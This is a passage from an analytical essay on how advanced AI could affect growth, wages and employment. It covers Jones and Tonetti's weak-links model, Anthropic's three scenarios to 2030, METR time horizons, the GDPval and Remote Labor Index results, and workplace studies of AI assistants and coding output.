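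Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much this matters. If tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP became free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same, GDP would be multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited software would add only about 2%. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. Making it unlimited would raise GDP by just under a fifth with their preferred σ of 0.3, as much as the economy Amodei describes would grow in one or two years. With σ at 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and with 0.75 GDP would more than triple. The low estimate depends heavily on σ, which economists have to infer from a period when no machine could do most cognitive work.

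Jones and Tonetti also let machines take over more tasks over time, including research. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American private business, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the second result mainly shows how quickly growth accelerates once no essential task needs people.

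The historical measurements behind these simulations are fragile, and Jones and Tonetti mark the draft as preliminary. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share of tasks automated each year, a step they call "heroic". On those estimates, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true automation rate was half their estimate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

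The most important result for workers is that labor's share of income eventually approaches 100% if 3% of tasks always need people, but falls to zero if machines can do everything. Labor's share rises in the first case because human work stays scarce while everything else becomes abundant. Yet when machines improve at the slower pace, GDP per person follows almost the same path in both cases for 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of steady growth which one was coming.

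The same weak links that slow growth also keep human work valuable. In slides from November, Jones (2025) gave radiologists as an example of workers whose wages can stay high, "at least for a while", because they do the tasks AI does not. It is therefore hard to accept Amodei's forecast of fast growth while rejecting his forecast of labor displacement, since growth of 10 to 20% a year requires AI to remove most of the weak links, which are the main protection for wages. Slow growth does not guarantee office jobs, though, because AI could take over most cognitive work while adding less than a fifth to GDP, leaving displaced staff to compete for the remaining physical jobs.

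Jones and Tonetti report a much lower estimate from 2024, when the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, adding less than 1% to productivity in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest because AI has become far more capable, and neither addresses what happens if AI can do any job. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) is still cautious, drawing the conclusion in its title from Jones's essay while accepting that AI will keep improving very rapidly. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes Korinek and Suh's scenarios among the benchmarks for its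 fastest-change case.

Much of this dispute is about AI rather than economics. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, far above Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, largely because its author expects earlier automation. How soon AI can do a task, how much computing power the task takes and whether any tasks will stay out of reach are technical questions on which economists have no special authority.

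*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) traces the divide largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks, which is partly a question about σ. Even if they agreed about the technology, economists could still disagree about how fast investment will follow automation, whether land and energy will become scarce, and what it costs to employ a person. These questions matter greatly during the transition. But a low σ cannot keep wages above the floor once machines can do every task, because the point at which wages reach the floor in Korinek and Suh's model does not depend on σ.

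### Physical work and the human touch

The most obvious remaining bottleneck is physical work. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still be caring for confused dementia patients at night, rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classrooms for at least several more decades. Such work can be harder to automate than it looks. Under what is known as Moravec's paradox, tasks that feel effortless to us, for example walking over uneven ground, can take a machine a great deal of computation.

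If AI comes to control capable robots, as Amodei expects, the wage ceiling also applies to physical work, with *r* covering the robot, its energy and the AI that runs it. If a robot electrician rents for $60 an hour and works twice as fast as a person, human electricians could earn up to $30 an hour. Robots have to be cheap as well as skilled to push wages down, and building millions of them takes longer than copying software. Physical work could therefore support wages for some time after AI had mastered office work, though less well if millions of former office workers retrained as electricians.

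A different objection is that people will keep some jobs even if machines can do them better. The economist Daniel Susskind describes three limits on automation that could preserve such jobs. One is comparative advantage, though he concedes that it doesn't guarantee enough work or a living wage. The others are customers' preference for a person to do the work and the moral belief that a person ought to do it.

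Wages can rise above the ceiling when buyers specifically want a person to do the work, because no amount of computing power can replace that person. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet human chess has become more popular. Some people also prefer handmade furniture, or want a nurse who can feel sympathy as well as recognize distress. But these preferences can change. Susskind suggests that a large enough improvement in results could outweigh them, and Restrepo asks whether anyone would refuse far better AI treatment for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

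Moral limits may be firmer where the objection does not depend on results. People who want human judges because they expect fairer verdicts might change their minds if an AI judge made fewer mistakes, but someone who believes that only a human may sentence another to prison will not. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", with priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. However, reserving work for people also reduces output. In one simulation, a government that slows automation to maximize wage growth eventually gives up almost all of the output the economy could have produced.

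These jobs could support nearly everyone only if people spent enough on them. Suppose people spent 5% of national income on services they wanted only from humans, and the whole workforce lived on that money. Workers now receive about two thirds of national income, so the economy would have to become about 13 times larger for their average pay to match today's. At Amodei's growth rates of 10 to 20% a year, that would take 14 to 27 years.

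## A model of the US economy to 2030 from Anthropic's economists

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper that Anthropic published in September 2026, models the US economy month by month to January 2030. Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, whose separate work on full automation and on weak links reaches rather different conclusions, wrote it with Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. The model has three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme change. The economists write that these are not predictions, attach no probabilities to them, and think that nobody can yet rule out any of the three.

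Anthropic has the same commercial interest here as in Amodei's essay. But the paper sets out every equation and input, so its assumptions are easier to challenge than the essay's. Anthropic's accompanying interactive tool, *What will our economic future look like?*, also lets readers change the main inputs.

### The assumptions about AI

The model divides workers into two groups. In the model, AI can do some of the tasks in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employed 62.4% of American workers in 2025. AI can do none of the tasks in the other group, which includes electricians, cooks and truck drivers. The split is crude. For example, registered nurses count as cognitive workers in the paper, but nursing appears in the interactive tool as a job that displaced coders might move into.

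The scenarios differ in how far AI spreads by 2030 and in how much trouble a given amount of AI causes for workers.

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: share of all work that AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's resulting share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work, relative to no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.23 times |
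| Autonomy: share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Ease of finding work in the other group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The last row compares an unemployed cognitive worker's chance of finding a job in the other group with the chance of someone who already belongs to that group. In past US data, the ratio was about 0.17. The economists lower it in two scenarios because they expect switching to be harder when many people attempt it at once.

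For mid-2026, the economists estimate capability at 14%, based on how people use Claude, and adoption at 10%, based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. Together, these estimates imply that AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and in the extreme scenario AI's share of work has to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years.

Even so, the extreme scenario falls well short of what Amodei calls powerful AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, writes that AI in this scenario does almost all knowledge work autonomously, but the scenario's inputs imply a smaller share. AI can do or help with 80% of cognitive work, and people use it for 60% of that, so it is involved in 48% of cognitive work. The 90% in the table is the share of that 48% that AI does autonomously.

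### From productivity to pay and jobs

In the substantial scenario, AI is involved in 30% × 40% = 12% of all work and makes that work 1.57 times as productive, which lowers its cost by 0.45 in natural logarithms. Labor accounts for 60% of costs, so productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3%.

Who receives this gain depends on how quickly investors can add capital. If they could supply any amount at the usual return, the whole gain would go to workers, and wages would be 5.5% higher than without AI. But investors have only a few years before 2030 to build data centers and other equipment, so capital is scarce. Its rental price is 4.6% higher, and wages are only 1.9% higher before the model accounts for unemployment.

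Labor's share of income changes for three reasons. When AI automates a task, the entire wage bill for that task moves to capital, however small the saving. Net of new tasks, this lowers the logarithm of labor's share by 0.75 × 0.12 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.068. The work people still do then becomes a weak link and accounts for a larger part of total spending, which adds back 0.020. Scarce capital also accounts for a larger part, which subtracts 0.015. The net change is about −0.062, which reduces labor's share from 60% to roughly 56%.

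In the model, the economy comes to need fewer cognitive workers and more of other workers. In the substantial scenario, 2.5% of all workers lose their place in cognitive work by 2030, including 1.8% who have moved to non-cognitive work and 0.7% who still need to. In the extreme scenario, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact …* (2026).

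| Result in January 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
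| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The job figures depend heavily on two assumptions, one of which concerns demand. The economists set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so when AI makes a task cheaper, buyers want only about half a percent more of it for each percent off the price. Cognitive jobs therefore shrink even where AI only helps people work faster, much as cotton jobs did after demand for cloth was satisfied. The economists acknowledge that published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, and some economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether the exposed occupations would shrink at all.

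The other assumption, which applies in all three scenarios, is that each year cognitive wages close half of the gap to the level at which everyone would have a job. The economists admit that the literature offers no agreed value for this speed. If pay adjusted immediately, cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would earn 42% less than without AI, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If pay closed a tenth of the gap each year, they would end up earning 2.8% more than without AI, with 24% of them unemployed. The 17.9% unemployment rate is therefore one point in a wide range, and a lower rate would mean deeper pay cuts.

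### Who receives the gain

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn practically the same as they would without AI. The table shows that they receive 45.2% of a GDP that is 1.324 times as large as it would be without AI. That is about 60% of the smaller GDP (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60), the same share they would receive without AI. The paper's own total, which adds up the wages of the two groups, is 0.5% higher than without AI.

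*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) charts GDP in 2030, in 2025 prices, at $33.6 trillion without AI and $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario. Workers would receive about $20.1 trillion in both cases, but income from capital would be 81% higher in the extreme scenario, at $24.3 trillion instead of $13.4 trillion.

Workers' total wages stay flat because the wages paid in cognitive occupations fall by 31% and those paid in other occupations rise by nearly the same dollar amount. The economists calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They say transfers on this scale have no precedent as a response to technological change.

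Owners of capital receive exactly the whole gain partly by coincidence, because the result depends on how readily the supply of capital grows. The economists assume that a 1% rise in capital's rental price increases its supply by 3%, and they rerun the extreme scenario with other values. Workers' total income in each run is labor's share multiplied by GDP.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its price | GDP, compared with no AI | Labor's share | Workers' total income, compared with no AI |
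|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | 41.2% | −17% |
| 3% | +32.4% | 45.2% | about the same |
| 6% | +37.2% | 46.9% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | 49.1% | +17% |

Owners of capital receive at least three quarters of the gain in every row, but workers may do noticeably better or much worse than the headline result suggests. The economists chose 3%, half of a long-run estimate, which they say is more than saving at historical rates would supply in five years. They chose this figure because AI runs mostly on computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and companies can build in a year or two.

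Even this looks optimistic given the investment it would require. In the extreme scenario the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The paper assumes about $3.50 of capital for each dollar of annual output, so investors would have to add some $66 trillion in three and a half years, about one and a half times the scenario's GDP in 2030. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out that power plants, data centers and robotic factories take many years to build. If capital is added more slowly, the economy grows less and workers are worse off in absolute terms.

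Capital also explains much of the difference between this scenario and Jones's more cautious work. Jones and Tonetti calculated that unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by just under a fifth, and Conversable Economist expects changes of that size to take a few decades. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain reaches 32% by 2030, with AI contributing to less than half of cognitive work. The scenario uses a higher elasticity of substitution, 0.5 instead of 0.3, but measured productivity rises by only 13%. Most of the remaining growth comes from extra capital.

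Workers can also lose from AI that is not very impressive. The economists combine the capability, adoption and productivity of the substantial scenario with the disruptiveness of the extreme one and a slow supply of capital. GDP then rises by 7.2%, while workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would be without AI. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84% of the GDP gain, because AI has replaced many people without making their work much cheaper.

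### How the scenarios compare with the essay

Amodei describes sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year. The model reaches that rate only in its extreme scenario, and only toward the end. In that scenario, GDP is 40% higher in January 2030 than in mid-2026, an average of about 10% growth a year, and growth reaches 15.4% in the last twelve months. The economists stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics, so their model cannot show whether such growth would last.

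Only the same scenario comes near the 10 to 20% unemployment rate in Amodei's 2025 interview. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in any year of the 1990s dot-com boom, yet unemployment is only 4.6%. Growth that is fast for a rich country therefore does not have to bring mass unemployment, at least if AI has a part in only an eighth of all work.

His forecast about entry-level jobs is harder to compare with the model, which doesn't distinguish between junior and senior cognitive workers. If a fifth of cognitive jobs were entry-level, and half of those disappeared but no others did, cognitive employment would fall by 10%, which is between the declines in the substantial and extreme scenarios. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true without an upheaval as large as the extreme scenario if employers cut mostly junior positions. It could also fail despite large total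 job losses if employers spread the cuts evenly across junior and senior positions.

The model gives more support to Amodei's concern about who benefits. Labor's share of income falls in all three scenarios, by almost 15 percentage points in the extreme one. But the model does not divide capital income among households, so it does not show whether that income would go to a few founders or to millions of people with pensions. It also gives little support to his fear of a general underclass by 2030, since wages outside cognitive work rise by a third. That result depends heavily on the assumption that machines cannot do those jobs.

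### Omissions and outside criticism

Robotics is probably the model's most important omission for workers. Capable robots would raise GDP further, but they would compete with electricians and cooks, whose higher pay keeps workers' total income from falling in the extreme scenario. They would also take the jobs that displaced office workers move into. If robotics advances quickly before 2030, the model probably understates growth and overstates how well workers would do.

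The model assumes that buyers exist for everything the economy can produce, so it leaves out falling demand, which would reduce both growth and employment. For example, an office worker who loses a job may stop eating out, and the restaurant may then lay off a cook. Nolan and Brown both point out this omission, which matters most in the extreme scenario because unemployment is already near 12% there without a fall in demand. However, the model also leaves out demand from building data centers, which could support employment while construction continues.

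Recessions and financial crises could also cause job losses unrelated to AI's abilities, and they might slow adoption by cutting off investment. Policies such as retraining or income support might reduce the harm to displaced workers. Brown mentions opposition to data centers and demands to pause AI development, either of which could slow both growth and displacement.

The model also optimistically assumes that people who change occupations immediately earn the full wage of their new one, as when a programmer becomes an electrician. In the past, displaced workers who found new jobs typically took pay cuts of 10 to 20%. But the model also leaves out continued improvement in the older machines that already did some of the work before 2024, which the economists say could raise growth and help to sustain labor's share.

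Some reviewers thought the economists had underestimated AI's effect on research. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical tasks still limit research and new ideas take time to accumulate. Discoveries in the model also don't improve AI itself, so any self-improvement has to be included in the assumed productivity gains. The economists accept that their estimate is probably a lower bound. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe a rival model, GATE, in which AI-driven growth accelerates more easily than they had expected.

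Other economists consider the extreme scenario far too fast, including Ben Moll, who commented on an early version of the paper. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, but call growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest a baseline of 4 to 5%, slightly below growth in the substantial scenario's final year. They also point out, as Nolan reports, that an economy that became ten times richer in 15 years would grow by 16.6% a year. The extreme scenario ends at the same rate, because its 15.4% is a logarithmic change, equivalent to annual growth of 16.6%.

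Moll thinks such growth would require AI to spread faster than any earlier technology and begin to improve itself. People would also have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, there would have to be enough demand for all the new output, and no major AI-related cyber incident could destroy trust. Moll suspects that people in the industry expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the economy. Views on adoption are more restrained than the extreme scenario even at Anthropic, where co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to improve very fast but spread more slowly than most people assume.

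Moll has put money on this view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it, and three people staked $60,000 on it. At those stakes, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. That figure reflects only the odds that five people accepted, but it is one of the few probabilities available for something like the extreme scenario.

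Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that economic studies of AI concentrate on productivity and seldom examine which human needs the technology will meet. It also notes that broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. The modest scenario, which the interactive tool likens to the internet, adds only 0.4 points in its final year, so it may be too low even for that comparison. Some reviewers of Anthropic's paper also thought the scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

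The data could soon narrow the range. All three scenarios start from the same readings in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the economists would expect small effects on employment in 2026 under any of them. How much work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much time it saves would be more informative signs, because those inputs have to change before GDP or unemployment does.

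## Tests and workplace studies of AI on paid tasks

### How long a task AI can finish

In a footnote on the pace of AI progress, Amodei cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person about four hours. METR calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. AI usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person.

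According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at the same task. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as *P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*), where *P* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the AI has an 80% chance of success, is *H* divided by 4^(1/*b*), so it would be a quarter of *H* if *b* were 1.

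GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% reliability, but its success rate varied from task to task. It always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks it always completed could hand those over with some confidence.

The time horizon has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler et al., 2025) put it at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, but METR had so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).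 METR then added harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Amodei was right about the speed of AI progress, at least for software. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the older pace. Task length rose nearly sevenfold in about a year, from the four hours in Amodei's footnote to 27 hours, although the figures come from different sets of tasks. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low, but it turned out to be close to METR's November figure.

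The number's meaning for everyday work is less clear. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. Naam extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons would then be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

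Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, because Naam's 80% horizon is about as long as the 50% horizon METR measured two months later, and an 80% horizon must be shorter than a 50% horizon. People at these companies may also give AI some tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. But even a quarter of 27 hours is more than 30 times as long as 12 minutes, so much of the gap probably remains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents can do research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days if the tasks are well defined and a person directs the work, but everyday requests are often less clear.

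### Tests in many occupations

Testing Amodei's argument about cognitive breadth requires evidence from outside software. OpenAI's GDPval test, introduced in September 2025, includes tasks from 44 occupations in nine large US industries. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which call for products such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

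Claude Opus 4.1 initially scored highest, winning or drawing 47% of comparisons with experienced professionals, against 38.8% for GPT-5, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reported 13.7% for GPT-4o, which was released about 15 months before the test. OpenAI reported scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. On tasks of this kind, AI went from usually losing to professionals to usually matching or beating them in less than two years.

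More recent results mostly compare AI models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same tasks but calculates Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, from blind comparisons between models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on an updated version, which means it would lose about 56% of their direct comparisons. The newer model may have scored lower because it did less work on each task. Artificial Analysis noted that it took only 24 turns per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45.

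The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on much harder work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with one that a paid professional produced. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a paying client would accept it.

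*Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the test in October 2025, reported that the best agent completed six projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, or about 39 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The older GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten professionals in 83% of GDPval comparisons, so scores depend heavily on which paid tasks a test includes.

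Project length explains only part of the difference. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, or an average of about 25 hours each. That is close to the horizon METR measured for the best models in November, meaning the length of software task that they complete successfully half the time. Fable 5 predates those models, but many of the freelance projects also require an AI to look at a drawing, 3D model or video and notice what a client would dislike.

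Amodei writes in another footnote that AI is advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension", and that its uneven abilities may therefore not matter in the end. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in one field is a hundredth of its horizon in another, and both double every 3.6 months, the weaker field is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years. If they double every seven months, it is nearly four years behind.

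Such a lag would give some workers time to change fields, but probably not the ones in Amodei's example. Junior staff in finance, consulting and law all produce the reports, slides and spreadsheets that GDPval tests, and AI improved at all of these at the same time. His argument is weaker for white-collar work as a whole, because video editors and architects may have years longer than junior consultants.

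### Why passing a test differs from holding a job

METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Its human testers know little about a project's background, so their times resemble a new hire's rather than an experienced employee's. Most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most jobs also require dealing with other people and have no automatic test of success. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people assess the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

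GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid some of these problems because they cover more occupations and people assess the work. But the tasks still come with instructions and a clear end. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but they think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. An employee also has to find out what a client really wants, remember what went wrong last month and decide which task to do next.

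Mistakes also add up. If AI gets each step of a ten-step project right 80% of the time, it gets all ten right only 11% of the time (0.8^10). Someone has to check its work, but using AI often still saves time. Let *t* be the hours a person needs to do a task alone, *c* the hours needed to check the AI's attempt, and *p* the AI's chance of success. If the person catches every failure and redoes the task from scratch, the work takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*t* hours on average. Using AI therefore saves time whenever *c* is less than *pt*.

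If AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 27 hours, using it saves time on average when checking its work takes less than 13.5 hours. If checking takes three hours, the average time per task falls from 27 hours to 16.5. The employer still needs someone able to do the whole task, but three people can now do the work of almost five. Whether the other two keep their jobs depends on whether customers want more of the product. AI can therefore reduce employment in an occupation long before it can do all the work of any one job in it. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, described the favorable case, saying people could use AI to offload some of their work and do "potentially higher value things".

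### Beginners, experts and AI that works alone

Amodei's claim that AI overtakes the least able workers first and then moves up to more able ones fits the coding results well. He notes that Opus 4.5 outscored every job candidate in Anthropic's history on an engineering test the company often gives to applicants. In several workplace experiments, beginners gained the most from AI, though his claim might lead us to expect them to suffer most.

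*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant solved 14% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents solved 34% more, while the best agents' rate hardly changed. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The assistant had learned from past conversations, so it probably passed on what the best agents already knew.

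*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The quality of work rose by 43% among below-average performers who used GPT-4 and by 17% among the others. On a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it, however, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who did not. AI advice can also widen gaps in performance. Otis and colleagues (2023) gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about a fifth, while the others, who had asked for help with harder problems, did about a tenth worse.

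In all three experiments, AI only gave advice or drafts, and a person remained responsible for the work. This limit affects who benefits from AI in the model that Ide and Talamàs (2025) present in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In the model, people with less knowledge do routine work and pass problems they cannot solve to people who know more. The least knowledgeable do best when AI can only assist, while the most knowledgeable do best when AI can also work on its own, which also raises total output further.

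A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a beginner can solve 20% of the problems that come up, AI 60%, and an expert 90%. Beginners and computing power are both plentiful. Each worker can ask only one helper, and answering a request for help takes a quarter as long as working on a problem. Pay is measured in solved problems per unit of working time.

| What AI can do | Beginner's pay | Expert's pay |
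|---|---|---|
| Assist people only, solving 60% of problems | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Also work alone, solving 60% | 0.48 | 3.00 |
| Also work alone, solving 90% | 0.72 | 0.90 |

If AI can only assist, its computing power has no other use and costs almost nothing. A beginner solves 60% of problems with its help and keeps the whole gain. An expert has time to help five beginners, each of whom then solves 90%. The expert pays each beginner 0.60 and keeps the remaining 0.30, for a total of 1.50.

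Once AI can also work alone, its time is worth 0.60, because it could produce that much by itself. Beginners must then pay for its help, and their income falls to 0.48. Experts gain because they can direct AI workers, which need help less often than beginners do. One expert can supervise ten AI workers and keep 10 × 0.30 = 3.00.

The experiments with assistants therefore neither contradict nor support Amodei, since he is writing about AI that works alone. The last row of the table, however, complicates his argument. When AI becomes as good as the expert, the expert loses the supervision income and the beginner earns more. So AI that rises from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top does not necessarily create an underclass. But the example assumes that there is always another problem worth solving. If customers are limited and AI can serve them all, the beginner may have no work.

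### Which weaknesses developers have fixed

Training AI models to close gaps in their abilities, as Amodei describes, has worked best where software can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, so they need a reliable way to recognize success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up after reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in 2024. It warns that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

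METR's November tests included such tasks. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that AI was improving at work that is hard to score, so these weaknesses may shrink.

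The Remote Labor Index gives another reason not to treat these weaknesses as permanent. The best score rose more than sixfold in nine months, even though no software can decide whether a client would accept an animation. The best AI still failed on 84% of the projects. AI also continues to have difficulty with complicated documents. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in 31% of attempts on a test of reasoning over professional documents, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Amodei's "often, within just a few months" describes faulty hands in pictures better than it describes these weaknesses.

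### More code, but not as much more software

Programmers offer the best chance to see what happens when AI becomes very good at one part of a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, so most of the extra changes were probably not junk. But developers with a target to meet can also split their work into smaller changes, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure how much customers gained.

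According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Both figures could be right if writing code takes about 36% of the time needed for a release. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/2.8), where *s* is the share of time spent writing code. This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 36%. At that share, even if writing code took no time, releases would increase by only 56%, because developers would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. The weak links that Jones describes for the whole economy can limit a single team in the same way. The calculation is rough, since 180% is the largest increase in coding activity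 the researchers found and some of the extra code may have had little value.

More releases protect programmers' jobs only if people want the additional software. So far, the download figures show little sign of the surge in demand that kept cotton mills hiring, although downloads do not measure spending and new products can take time to find users.

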